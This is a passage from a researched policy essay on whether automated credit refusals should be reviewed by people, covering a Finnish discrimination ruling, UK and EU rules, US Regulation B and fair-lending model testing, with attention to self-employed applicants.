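Few employees, however, have both the ability and the authority to assess an applicant individually. Front-desk staff are the most likely to hear an applicant's explanation, but according to HIIG they are allowed to decide only in exceptional cases that need an individual solution. Analysts have the authority but mainly see yellow files. Sending every red file to an analyst would put it before someone who can decide, without relying on the software to flag the cases it cannot assess properly.

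Züger and colleagues recommend that systems pass doubtful cases to people and that staff be able to bypass the system in non-standard situations, but they don't call for a person to examine every file before a refusal. They believe that full automation without such exceptions would most likely have led to inappropriate outcomes in the cases they heard about.

That judgement comes from a qualitative interview study that didn't measure outcomes. It doesn't report how many special cases there were, how often analysts reverse red results, or whether the borrowers approved this way repaid. The researchers say that comparing the arrangement with a fully automated one was beyond their scope. About half the interviewees worked for lenders, which value experience highly, and people tend to remember the exceptions that turned out well. The study does show how a correct figure can lead to a wrong refusal,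 and that some bankers take this seriously enough to work around their own systems, but it can't show how many wrong refusals a person reading the files would prevent.

### Judging the person and not the group

A second argument is that it is unfair to refuse someone a loan because of how other people behaved, even if the model is right more often than any analyst.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, legal scholars at KU Leuven, make the general case for human oversight in *Better together?* (2025), a study of the EU's AI Act. They argue that it can bring empathy and sensitivity to context, so that decisions take account of individual circumstances. Their example is a teacher who extends a failing student's deadlines after learning from him that he looks after his siblings. They acknowledge that overseers may rely too heavily on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but say the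 extra safeguard still seems preferable from a regulator's point of view.

The comparison with lending is limited, because a teacher can give a struggling student more time out of compassion, but a lender that approves a loan out of compassion may leave the borrower with a debt she can't repay. Empathy helps a credit applicant when it helps the reviewer judge more accurately what she can afford.

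A legal ruling in Finland applied this principle. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him credit. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an account by the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, reports that he had no payment defaults on file. The scoring system rated him on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company didn't ask about his income, and he would have met its criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

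Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018. It set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the ban. The company had six months to comply, according to the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) quotes the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal accepted that lenders do business for profit and have a legitimate reason to assess creditworthiness, but it understood this as an assessment of "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender could not decide solely by applying a statistical model of how others behave to one person. The tribunal listed facts the company should have considered, including the applicant's income, spending, debts, assets and type of employment contract.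 It also held that the company had not shown that data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay.

Svea Ekonomi objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria and announced an appeal, but it never filed one, so the decision became final. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, expected the decision to matter beyond this case. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, she said that other creditors also appeared to score applicants without assessing their solvency individually.

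A second Finnish authority acted against the same company a year later. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish press release republished by the EU's data protection board, concerns a separate complaint about an upper age limit. The ombudsman found that the automated process had not considered the applicant's financial position, and ordered the company to change its assessment and explain its logic. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, later recommended that all banks granting consumer credit consider the tribunal's interpretation. It reminded them to use adequate, verified information about income, which they could generally supplement with statistical methods.

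This case gives considerable support to having a person read every file, but none of these authorities told lenders to do so. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's office has said that automation by itself isn't the problem. Software can process every fact on the tribunal's list. A lender that refused the freelance translator because of her own taxable profit would have assessed her individually in the tribunal's sense and still misjudged her. The ruling is therefore a strong argument against deciding on group statistics alone, but the case for a human reader also needs the argument that documents contain facts the software doesn't receive.

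A human reviewer can also judge an applicant by group, as the credit department did when it avoided a whole sector after one default. A duty to examine the file would help only if the reviewer had to give reasons drawn from that applicant's papers.

### Why the review should come first

A review after a refusal can correct the decision, but often too late for the applicant to use the loan. A family that needs a deposit by Friday, for example, may already have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. If someone at the lender reads the file before the refusal is issued, they can catch a mistake before it affects the applicant.

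The Finnish man had to wait far longer. Svea Ekonomi first told him that it did not need to justify its decision. The ombudsman's investigation took more than a year, and the ruling came two years and eight months after he had tried to buy his materials. He had made a discrimination complaint, and an ordinary review should be much quicker. But he got the ruling because he asked for reasons, rejected the first answer and found an authority willing to take up his case.

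The Berlin experts say many applicants know too little about lenders' criteria to do the same. Someone who believes the refusal was correct also has no reason to contest it.

The case for reading every file is much stronger if the people who ask for a review have no better cases than those who don't. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and a careful reviewer would reverse 60 of those refusals. If 100 people ask for a review and their cases are no better than average, the reviewer will find only about six of the 60. If applicants with a good explanation are much more likely to ask, the same 100 requests might include 40 of them. Reading every file would find all 60, but the lender would have to examine 1,000 files instead of 100. These numbers are invented, and real figures on who asks for a review are hard to find.

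Reviewing every file before a refusal would also burden applicants. The lender would have to collect payslips, accounts or contracts from people it now refuses on a score alone, and data protection law requires lenders to collect no more than they need. Sargeant and Magnusson note that in online shop credit, where the loan is tied to one purchase, detailed background checks can be difficult or even impossible. Few people would want to upload two years of tax accounts to pay for a small purchase in instalments. The argument for review before refusal is more convincing for a car loan or a mortgage, where the stakes are higher and the applicant expects to provide documents anyway.

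### Referring only non-standard applicants

A narrower proposal would require an analyst to review non-standard applications and leave the rest to the software. The review would still come before the refusal, when it does the most good, and lenders would need far fewer analysts. This is also closer to what Züger and colleagues recommend. But the lender would have to identify non-standard applicants before anyone had read their files.

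Some non-standard applicants are easy to identify. An application form can record self-employment, and software can count the entries in a thin file. A rule could also refer anyone whose income fell by more than a quarter in a year to a human reviewer. The translator's profit fell by 41%, so the rule would catch her if the lender collects two years of figures. If it collects only the latest year, her application looks like that of someone who has always earned 24,000 euros. The man with the severance payment would probably appear to have no income, and a rule written for freelancers would miss him. An employee who earned less last year because of a long illness might have ordinary payslips by now.

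Wider triggers for human review catch more self-employed and other non-standard applicants, but they also refer many applicants who have no unusual circumstances to explain. If the triggers are widened far enough, selective review costs nearly as much as having a person examine every file before a refusal.

The choice of trigger can also create legal trouble. If a lender sent all new mothers to a slower queue, one of them could argue that it treated her worse because of maternity, a protected characteristic in Britain. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that good motives are generally no defence to direct discrimination under British law, whereas a lender can justify a neutral rule if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A trigger based on a change in income would therefore be safer than one based on motherhood, and one based on a thin credit file would be safer than one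 based on nationality.

Applicants could also flag their own files as unusual. Before the system decides, the form could ask whether the figures give a misleading picture and, if so, why. This would bring back some of the problem with reviews on request, since applicants would have to know that their situation is unusual. But every applicant would see the question, and answering it takes less confidence than contesting a refusal. Some would say yes merely to have a person review their file. A lender could limit this by asking for a supporting document.

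A lender could also select files by the reason for the refusal. If the income figure decided the result, an analyst should examine the file, whatever the applicant's job or background, because the applicant's papers might well change that result. This would catch the translator and the man with the severance payment without the lender having to define a non-standard applicant. It would miss the recent migrant whose score failed because she had little credit history, so the lender would need a second rule to cover her.

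## The case for automated refusals with review on request

A lender that can't have a person read every refused file can write rules for which ones to read, or let applicants decide. In the second case, software refuses the application, the lender tells the applicant why, and a person reviews the file if the applicant asks. Supporters argue that this is faster, cheaper and more consistent than having a person read everything, and that reviewers spend their time on people who have something to add.

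Britain moved closer to this view with the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, according to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act* supporting documents page. The Act permits automated refusals if lenders offer safeguards such as human review, so the case for this approach depends partly on how well these reviews work.

### Speed, consistency and better evidence

The UK government argues for automation in general terms. Its *Data Use and Access Act enactment impact assessment* says one aim of the Act is to let organisations develop and use data safely in new ways. In its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the government expects AI to bring consumers faster and more responsive services and to make firms more productive. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the costs and benefits of the regulator's new guidance,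 adds that automated decisions can apply rules more consistently.

The ICO quotes only a small saving from the Act itself. The government expects businesses to spend about £4.7 million a year less on legal advice about using AI. Divided among the 44,000 or so British businesses that the ICO estimates make automated decisions, that is about £107 each a year, slightly less than the £111 the ICO allows each organisation for reading its guidance once. Lenders that want more automation probably hope to save staff time instead.

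Speed mostly benefits applicants whom the software approves, and they would get their answer just as quickly if a person read every refusal. A quick answer helps someone who fails the automated check only if she can act on it. If the lender tells her immediately that the income it counted was too low, she can send her accounts the same evening or apply elsewhere.

One argument for automated refusals is consistency, since two analysts can read the same accounts and disagree about whether to add back the cost of a van. Software applies one rule to everybody, so an applicant's chances don't depend on who is on duty, and a manager who finds a bad rule can correct it for all later applicants. But a bad rule also does more damage than a careless analyst, because a rule that mishandles parental leave does so in every such application until somebody notices. The ICO acknowledges that the advantages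 that make automation attractive can also make its errors more harmful. Consistency is fair only between applicants who are alike in the ways that matter, and the translator who took leave had very different prospects from the one who lost her main client, even though their figures were the same.

The argument about evidence seems better to me than either of these. An applicant knows things about her finances that the lender doesn't.

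A self-employed applicant knows whether last year's drop in income has an explanation and whether she can prove it. Someone whose debts are too high for her salary often has nothing to add, and a human review will only confirm the refusal. A reviewer who reads the file before the refusal sees only what the lender asked for at the start, perhaps a single year's figures. An applicant who knows why she was refused can send a document that addresses that reason. A review on request may therefore rest on better evidence than a review before the refusal, provided the lender gave her the real reason.

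### How far lenders have automated

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 edition. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

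The survey also covered AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions by staff. It also reports that 46% had agents that act within fixed rules and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, interprets this as reluctance to let autonomous systems make high-impact decisions.

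Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* gives the 2024 share of AI uses with some degree of automated decision-making as 55%, and the ICO reports that only 2% of automated uses that year were fully autonomous. These percentages count systems, and one credit-scoring system may decide more cases than a hundred others together. They therefore don't show what share of credit refusals software makes alone, or that people make nearly all lending decisions. A program that refuses everyone below a minimum score can turn down thousands of people a month, although it isn't an AI agent and some firms may not count it as AI at all.

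Firms' own descriptions also make automated decisions harder to count. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support" because a person remains involved to some extent. A lender whose staff merely pass on red results might describe its system the same way, and then fail to offer the review that the law requires.

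IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The software companies SAS and Microsoft took part in producing the research and have an interest in that forecast. In the same survey, 63% of the leaders said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than one they could explain. This matters more to refused applicants than the forecast does, because they can't send the right document if the lender doesn't know why the application was refused.

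Some regulated firms doubt that a person can take part in every decision as AI agents spread. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three roundtables held in late 2025, at which several participants from banks and insurers wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They were discussing AI in finance generally, and their argument supports testing at least as much as it supports review on request.

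### What it costs to read the files

Suppose a lender refuses 6,000 applications a month and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each file. Reading every file would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 13 full-time reviewers at 150 hours each. If 900 of the refused applicants are self-employed, reading only their files would take 300 hours, the work of two reviewers.

A review on request probably takes longer per file, because the reviewer has to read new documents and write an answer. The table allows 40 minutes for it. All the figures are invented.

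| Files that a person reads | Files a month | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 6,000 | 2,000 | About 13 |
| Refusals of self-employed applicants | 900 | 300 | 2 |
| Requests, if 2% of refused applicants ask | 120 | 80 | About half a post |
| Requests, if 10% ask | 600 | 400 | Just under 3 |

Review on request is very cheap if 2% of refused applicants ask for it. At 7.5%, or 450 requests, it costs as much as reading every self-employed applicant's file, and if half ask, it costs as much as reading every file. The lender's saving depends on most people not asking. This gives it a reason to keep the review hard to find, particularly since, as the ICO points out, the people affected by a bad automated decision often bear the consequences, rather than the organisation that made it.

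The cost argument against reading every refused file is convincing for small purchases in instalments and much weaker for larger loans. If a careful reader would reverse 6% of the 6,000 refusals, there are 360 mistakes to find, and finding each one takes about five and a half hours of reading, or about 222 euros at 40 euros an hour. A lender would lose money on this if it expected to earn 60 euros on a 1,000-euro loan, but would gain if it expected to earn 900 euros on a car loan, even if it ignored the benefit to the applicant.

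Twenty minutes may be too low an estimate. Analysts in the Berlin study typically decided one or two unclear cases a day. At two a day and 20 working days a month, the lender would need 150 analysts to read every refusal. Many refused files must be simpler than those cases, but a self-employed applicant's accounts may not be.

### From refusal to answer

The ICO's draft guidance sets out what a British lender should do when software has refused someone. For the freelance translator, the review would go as follows:

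1. The lender tells her about the automated refusal and, in the same message, explains how to challenge it. It does this for every applicant, not only when an employee thinks a review worthwhile.
2. It explains which factors led to the refusal and whether another company's data influenced it. She learns that the income figure was decisive, so she needs to write to the lender and not to the credit bureau.
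3. She sends both years' accounts, the equipment invoice, proof of her parental leave and recent invoices. She has separate rights to comment, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, but she can use all three in one message.
4. A reviewer with authority to change the result examines her documents alongside the original data and corrects the income figure. The lender keeps a record of the review.
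5. The lender answers without undue delay. If her request arrived on 8 March, she must have an answer by 8 April. If the case is complex, the lender can take until 8 June, but it must tell her so, and why, by 8 April.

The explanation affects the lender's workload as well as the applicant's chances. The ICO warns that unclear information can lead people to exercise their rights unnecessarily. An applicant who knows that the lender counted her debts correctly has less reason to ask for a review than one who has to guess.

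The month is an upper limit, and the reviewer's work takes less than an hour. A lender with enough staff could promise an answer within three working days and keep the application open until then, so the applicant wouldn't have to reapply. This would answer much of the objection that a review comes too late, though not for someone who needs the money the next day.

### Whether people ask

Critics say that few refused applicants will ask for a human review, and the ICO accepts that people often don't know when software has made a decision about them. The ICO also cites a government survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human involvement, but an applicant with these concerns won't ask for a review if she thinks a bank employee refused her.

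The objection could be tested with two figures, the take-up rate (the share of refused applicants who ask for a review) and the reversal rate (the share of reviews that change the result). The ICO says there is no single reliable count of people affected by automated decisions, so a national take-up rate can't be calculated from its figures. It lists handling requests as a cost to businesses but doesn't estimate how many requests they will get. Lenders should be able to calculate both rates from their own records. The ICO wants organisations to monitor review outcomes, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system, but its guidance on these safeguards doesn't tell them to publish the results.

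A reversal rate on its own could mislead. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 refused applicants ask for review and reviewers reverse 30 refusals. The rate is 50%, but if the lender made 360 mistakes, 330 remain. If 600 people ask and reviewers reverse 150 refusals, the rate falls to 25%, but five times as many applicants get the right answer. A rate near zero could mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers confirm whatever it produces.

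Figures from ombudsmen, or from appeal schemes for refused small-business loans, would need the same caution. People who take a case to an ombudsman have usually persisted after the lender's answer, and a business owner with an accountant is better prepared to appeal than a courier who applied on his phone. A high reversal rate among these cases would be good evidence that a second review finds mistakes, but not that enough people ask for one.

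A lender could cheaply test whether the review procedure itself puts people off. It could send half its refused applicants an ordinary link to the review page, and the other half a message that names the figure that led to the refusal, suggests a document to send and includes an upload button. If far more people in the second group asked for a review, the way the lender presented the review would explain much of the low take-up in the first group.

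The lender could also have a reviewer read a random sample of 300 files from refused applicants who didn't ask for a review, requesting documents where necessary. At 20 minutes each, this would take 100 hours, less than a month's work for one person. If the reviewer would reverse only two or three of the refusals, most of the applicants who didn't ask probably had little to add. If the number were nearer 18, matching the 6% rate among all refusals in the example, waiting for applicants to ask would be a poor way to find the mistakes.

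## The case for testing the system and giving reasons, as in the United States

A human review corrects one refusal at a time, and only if the reviewer spots the mistake. Supporters of a third approach would rather test and correct the system that produces the refusals. A lender that tests its software on thousands of past applications can find a rule that misjudges a whole group, including people who never complain, and correcting that rule helps later applicants. They also want each refused applicant to get the real reasons, so that she can correct a wrong entry or try another lender.

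American federal law comes closest to this approach. It bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and examiners visit lenders to check whether they comply. But its main rules on credit discrimination don't entitle a refused applicant to a human reviewer.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can do what oversight policies require of them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require a person to keep discretion over the result, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight.

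Green finds little evidence for any of these. A ban on solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add an employee who approves everything. A right to review afterwards relies on people who have already been harmed to use it, and many of them don't know how.

Giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, in his view, because they are bad at telling which outputs are wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often reject software's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. Explaining the output can make people trust bad advice more, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to check the output.

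Green's second objection is that a reviewer's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, let judges use a risk score in sentencing provided they kept their own discretion. Responsibility also shifts from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it. In a bank, an analyst could be blamed for confirming a refusal that resulted from management's income rule.

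He wants controls on the software rather than simply removing the people who oversee it. A public agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to approve before the agency could use the algorithm. If an algorithm leaves out something the decision requires, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it.

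For a lender, this would mean adding parental leave to the data or stopping the software from refusing parents on leave. Relying on an analyst to notice the leave wouldn't be enough. Green wrote about governments, although he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. His requirement of public approval is harder to apply to a private lender, which doesn't answer to voters. A financial supervisor is probably the nearest substitute for them.

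### What defenders of human review can answer

Green also mentions a contrary study, in which staff who used a risk tool to screen child-welfare cases in Allegheny County overrode many of its errors. This one result doesn't outweigh the larger body of research he cites, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the task and on how the organisation sets it up.

In lending, it matters a good deal what the analyst is asked to do. Judging whether a 15% default estimate is too high means setting one person's forecast against that of a model built from thousands of loans. But an analyst who finds the translator's equipment invoice has information the model lacked, and can correct the translator's income figure without being a better forecaster than the model.

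This is only a partial answer, because judges also know things about a defendant that the score leaves out. Green cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever the software emphasised. An analyst who opens a file already marked red may read the accounts looking for evidence that confirms the rating. A lender could reduce this risk by having the analyst work out the applicant's income from the documents before seeing the rating.

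Bad overrides also do different harm in court and in lending. A judge can detain someone the software would have released. If a lender's reviewers see only refusals, a bad override means a loan the borrower can't repay.

Green's point about false comfort is harder to answer, but it also applies to testing. A lender can show a supervisor a good test report as easily as an analyst's signature, and either may conceal a poor decision.

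### Reasons without a reviewer

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements it through Regulation B and an official commentary. The protected grounds, which Justia (2024) reproduces from a CFPB document, include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, but not self-employment.

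The American rules on credit discrimination cover business credit (CFPB overview page, *12 CFR Part 1002*). A freelancer who borrows to buy equipment therefore has some protection under them, whereas the EU's new consumer credit directive generally excludes her.

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of her right to receive them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient under the regulation's text, as quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a BankersOnline forum post.

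The reasons must also match the way the lender decided. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* distinguishes several cases:

- If a scoring system refused the application, the lender must name factors that the system actually scored.
- If a person decided, the reasons must come from what that person actually reviewed.
- If the score fell into a grey band and a person then refused, the reasons must come from both stages.
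- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

The commentary thus accepts refusals by both software and people, and requires accurate reasons for both. In September 2023 the CFPB (2023) issued a circular about lenders that use AI or complex models. These lenders cannot, "in many circumstances", rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulator's sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The circular explained an existing duty. The regulation and its commentary require lenders to name the real factors, with or without the circular.

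One method the commentary accepts for choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the freelance translator applied to an American lender that used this invented score:

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14 | 32 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 27 | 7 |
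| Time at address | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 23 | None |

The lender would give income as the first reason and length of credit history as the second. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it could just write "income". She wouldn't learn that the lender had used one year's taxable profit, although the EU's right to an explanation would cover that.

American applicants do have one right that resembles a review on request. If an applicant asks, a lender must consider credit history that no bureau reported, as long as it is of a type the lender would consider if a bureau had reported it. This could help a recent migrant with little recorded credit history who can prove that he repaid a loan no American bureau recorded. The lender may still consider his immigration status, and refusing him because he isn't a citizen isn't automatically discrimination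 by national origin.

### Part-time pay and freelance income

Regulation B comes closest to requiring individual assessment in its treatment of income. The CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.6* (as amended in 2026), requires lenders to consider the applicant's actual circumstances, not statistics about a group, when they judge income from part-time employment, alimony, child support, separate maintenance, retirement benefits or public assistance. A lender can't automatically discount such income or count it against an applicant that all her earnings come from a part-time job.

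The list doesn't mention self-employment. Suppose two hypothetical applicants each earn 2,500 dollars a month and would owe 800 dollars in monthly repayments, or 32% of income. One works part-time in a shop and the other is a full-time freelance designer. If the lender counts only 80% of each income, or 2,000 dollars, the repayments come to 40% of income and both applicants fail a 35% cap. The lender can't apply this flat discount to the shop assistant without looking at how reliable her pay is, but this part of the commentary doesn't prevent it from applying the discount to the designer.

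A designer who freelances three days a week could argue that her work is part-time employment too. The commentary doesn't settle this, and its examples are jobs rather than freelance work. It also lets lenders treat earnings from a secondary source differently from earnings from a primary one, which could hurt a courier who works for two platforms.

The protection has gaps even for people on the list. A lender may ignore income, or accept the total the applicant states without checking it. The commentary also allows lenders to assess income through a scoring system, so an individual assessment doesn't have to involve a person. But the list shows that a regulator can forbid automatic discounts for a type of income without requiring a person to review every application. Adding self-employment to the list would be a modest change to the rule's wording, and would help many of the applicants who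 are now refused because of a flat discount.

### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B also covered unintentional discrimination. Under its effects test, a lender broke the rules if a neutral-looking policy put a protected group at a disadvantage and the lender could not show a legitimate business need for it. Lawyers call this disparate impact, to distinguish it from disparate treatment, which is deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

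In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB published its final rule removing the effects test on 22 April 2026. It had received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. By then the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

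The amended rules took effect on 21 July. They still forbid neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people because of that characteristic.

Two lawsuits challenge the change. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* describes the first, filed in May. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims and that the old rule relied on legislative history. The plaintiffs compare the act's wording with employment law, under which the Supreme Court accepted such claims. Two of the four plaintiffs are companies that analyse data for lenders or sell software for finding bias in credit models, so they have a commercial interest in the old rule.

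They didn't ask the court to suspend the new rule in the meantime, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

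Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model* that courts have consistently read ECOA itself as banning disparate impact, so the plaintiffs have a serious case. Either way, mortgage lenders can't drop their tests, because disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether.

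The self-employed lose an indirect protection under the new rule. Suppose a lender counted freelance income at less than its full value, and as a result refused far more applicants of one national origin than of others. The effects test would have required the lender to show a business need for this practice, whereas the new rule would require a challenger to show that the lender meant to disadvantage those applicants.

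### What American lenders test

Black and colleagues give a rare account of system-level testing in practice. They approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. The interviews took place before the CFPB finalised its new rule.

Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a designated unit for this work. Lenders typically start by ranking their models by risk, and they look most closely at models that decide who gets a loan or at what price. Staff then check each input. A former regulator described green, yellow and red lists of variables, where red variables may not be used in a model and yellow ones need further analysis. An input can fail because it reveals a protected characteristic or correlates closely with one.

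For the riskiest models, many lenders also compare results between groups. They often use an adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approved 54% of women and 60% of men, the ratio would be 0.9. Outside mortgage lending, lenders usually don't record applicants' race, so they estimate it from surname and address.

If the gap looks too large, many lenders search for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts repayment about as well but treats the groups more equally. Most interviewees described a simple method called drop-one analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time, rebuild the model and check whether the gap shrinks. A model with 40 inputs yields 40 alternatives. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that perform within one or two per cent of the best. One engineer called drop-one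 "an old school method" that no longer works, and many others agreed that complex models need something better.

A lender that finds a fairer model may not use it. Business managers make that decision, and some accept no loss of accuracy. One participant described developers who would reject a model scoring 0.49 on a measure of predictive power because the existing one scored 0.5, although the same lenders let a model deteriorate by several per cent before they retrain it. Some lenders don't show developers the results of the discrimination tests, for fear that they would build race into the model, and tell them only that they must change something.

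A lawyer at one firm said the firm often doesn't test ordinary models built on credit data, because it is confident it could justify them. Others described work that mainly produced documents to satisfy an examiner. This is close to what Green fears from human oversight, and it weakens the claim that testing is the more dependable safeguard.

Supervisors made the biggest difference. One lawyer told the researchers that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that unpleasant examinations worried the firm more than lawsuits. Unlike a court, an examiner doesn't have to wait for a complaint, which matters when refused applicants can't see how the lender treated others. But supervisors gave little guidance on which test to use or how much accuracy a lender should give up, so practice varied widely. One engineer doubted they had seen two institutions do it the same way.

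The sample included no small lenders or state regulators, and people who do this work may describe it favourably. Even so, the findings make the 2026 change look serious, because if examinations were the main reason for testing, lenders may do less of it now that the CFPB no longer looks for unintended effects.

State legislatures have also taken up algorithmic discrimination. Black and colleagues cite Colorado's AI act of 2024 and a California bill of 2025, among other examples, but observe that recent proposals almost never provide for routine supervision. On their evidence, if lenders had to test their systems but no examiner checked the work, the tests would probably be much weaker.

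### What a good test can find

Testing can reveal errors that no one reading individual files would notice. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited an American online platform that approved and priced personal loans without human intervention. They doubted that adverse impact ratios prove much, since a group may have a lower approval rate simply because its members are riskier. They therefore compared the lender's profits on loans to different groups, which should be about equally profitable if the lender judges risk accurately.

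The researchers analysed 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. The lender wouldn't share its risk score, so the researchers built a similar model from the same data. That model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

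An analyst would have had almost no chance of noticing this. A difference of less than one percentage point in returns appears only across thousands of loans, and each woman's file could have looked reasonable. Including race and gender in the model would correct the error, but the researchers say this would violate fair-lending law.

### Self-employed applicants in the results

Even a careful lender may never run such a test for the self-employed. One engineer told Black and colleagues that tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too. Firms had little interest in testing for the rest because regulators seemed satisfied. If lenders neglect some protected characteristics, they are unlikely to test for self-employment, which the law doesn't protect.

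A model can pass the usual test and still refuse most self-employed people, as these invented figures show:

| Group | Applications | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed men | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Self-employed men | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Employed women | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Self-employed women | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The lender approves 62% of men and 62% of women, so the ratio of their approval rates is 1. The ratio of self-employed to employed approval rates is 0.43, but nobody calculates it. The gap might be justified if self-employed borrowers default more often, but the lender would need repayment data to know whether they do.

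Disparities affecting self-employed applicants should be easier to investigate than racial ones. The application form already records who is self-employed, so the lender doesn't have to guess from surnames, as it might for race. Since self-employment isn't a protected ground under ECOA, the lender can generally include it in the model to correct an error, which it can't do with race or sex. It could also search for a model that approves more self-employed applicants and predicts repayment at least as well. The obstacle is that nobody requires lenders to run these tests or make these changes.

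Outsiders will also find it harder to check why lenders refuse small firms. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, and exempted small-dollar transactions from the reporting rules. It wanted to reduce the reporting burden, but the reports could have shown how often lenders cited income when refusing small firms.

Testing by work status would still leave a problem that better statistics alone can't solve. Suppose 100 freelancers apply, all with the same fall in profit. Sixty had taken leave, and 5% of them would default. Forty had lost their main client, and 30% of them would default. That makes 15 defaults, so a model that gives each freelancer a 15% risk is right about the group. If the lender refuses everyone above 10%, it turns away all 100, including the 60 whose risk was only 5%.

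A test of the model's accuracy for freelancers would show no problem. The software could separate the two groups if the lender recorded the cause of the fall, but the lender would probably have to read some of the refused files to learn that the cause matters.

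## Whether automated assessment misjudges self-employed and other non-standard applicants

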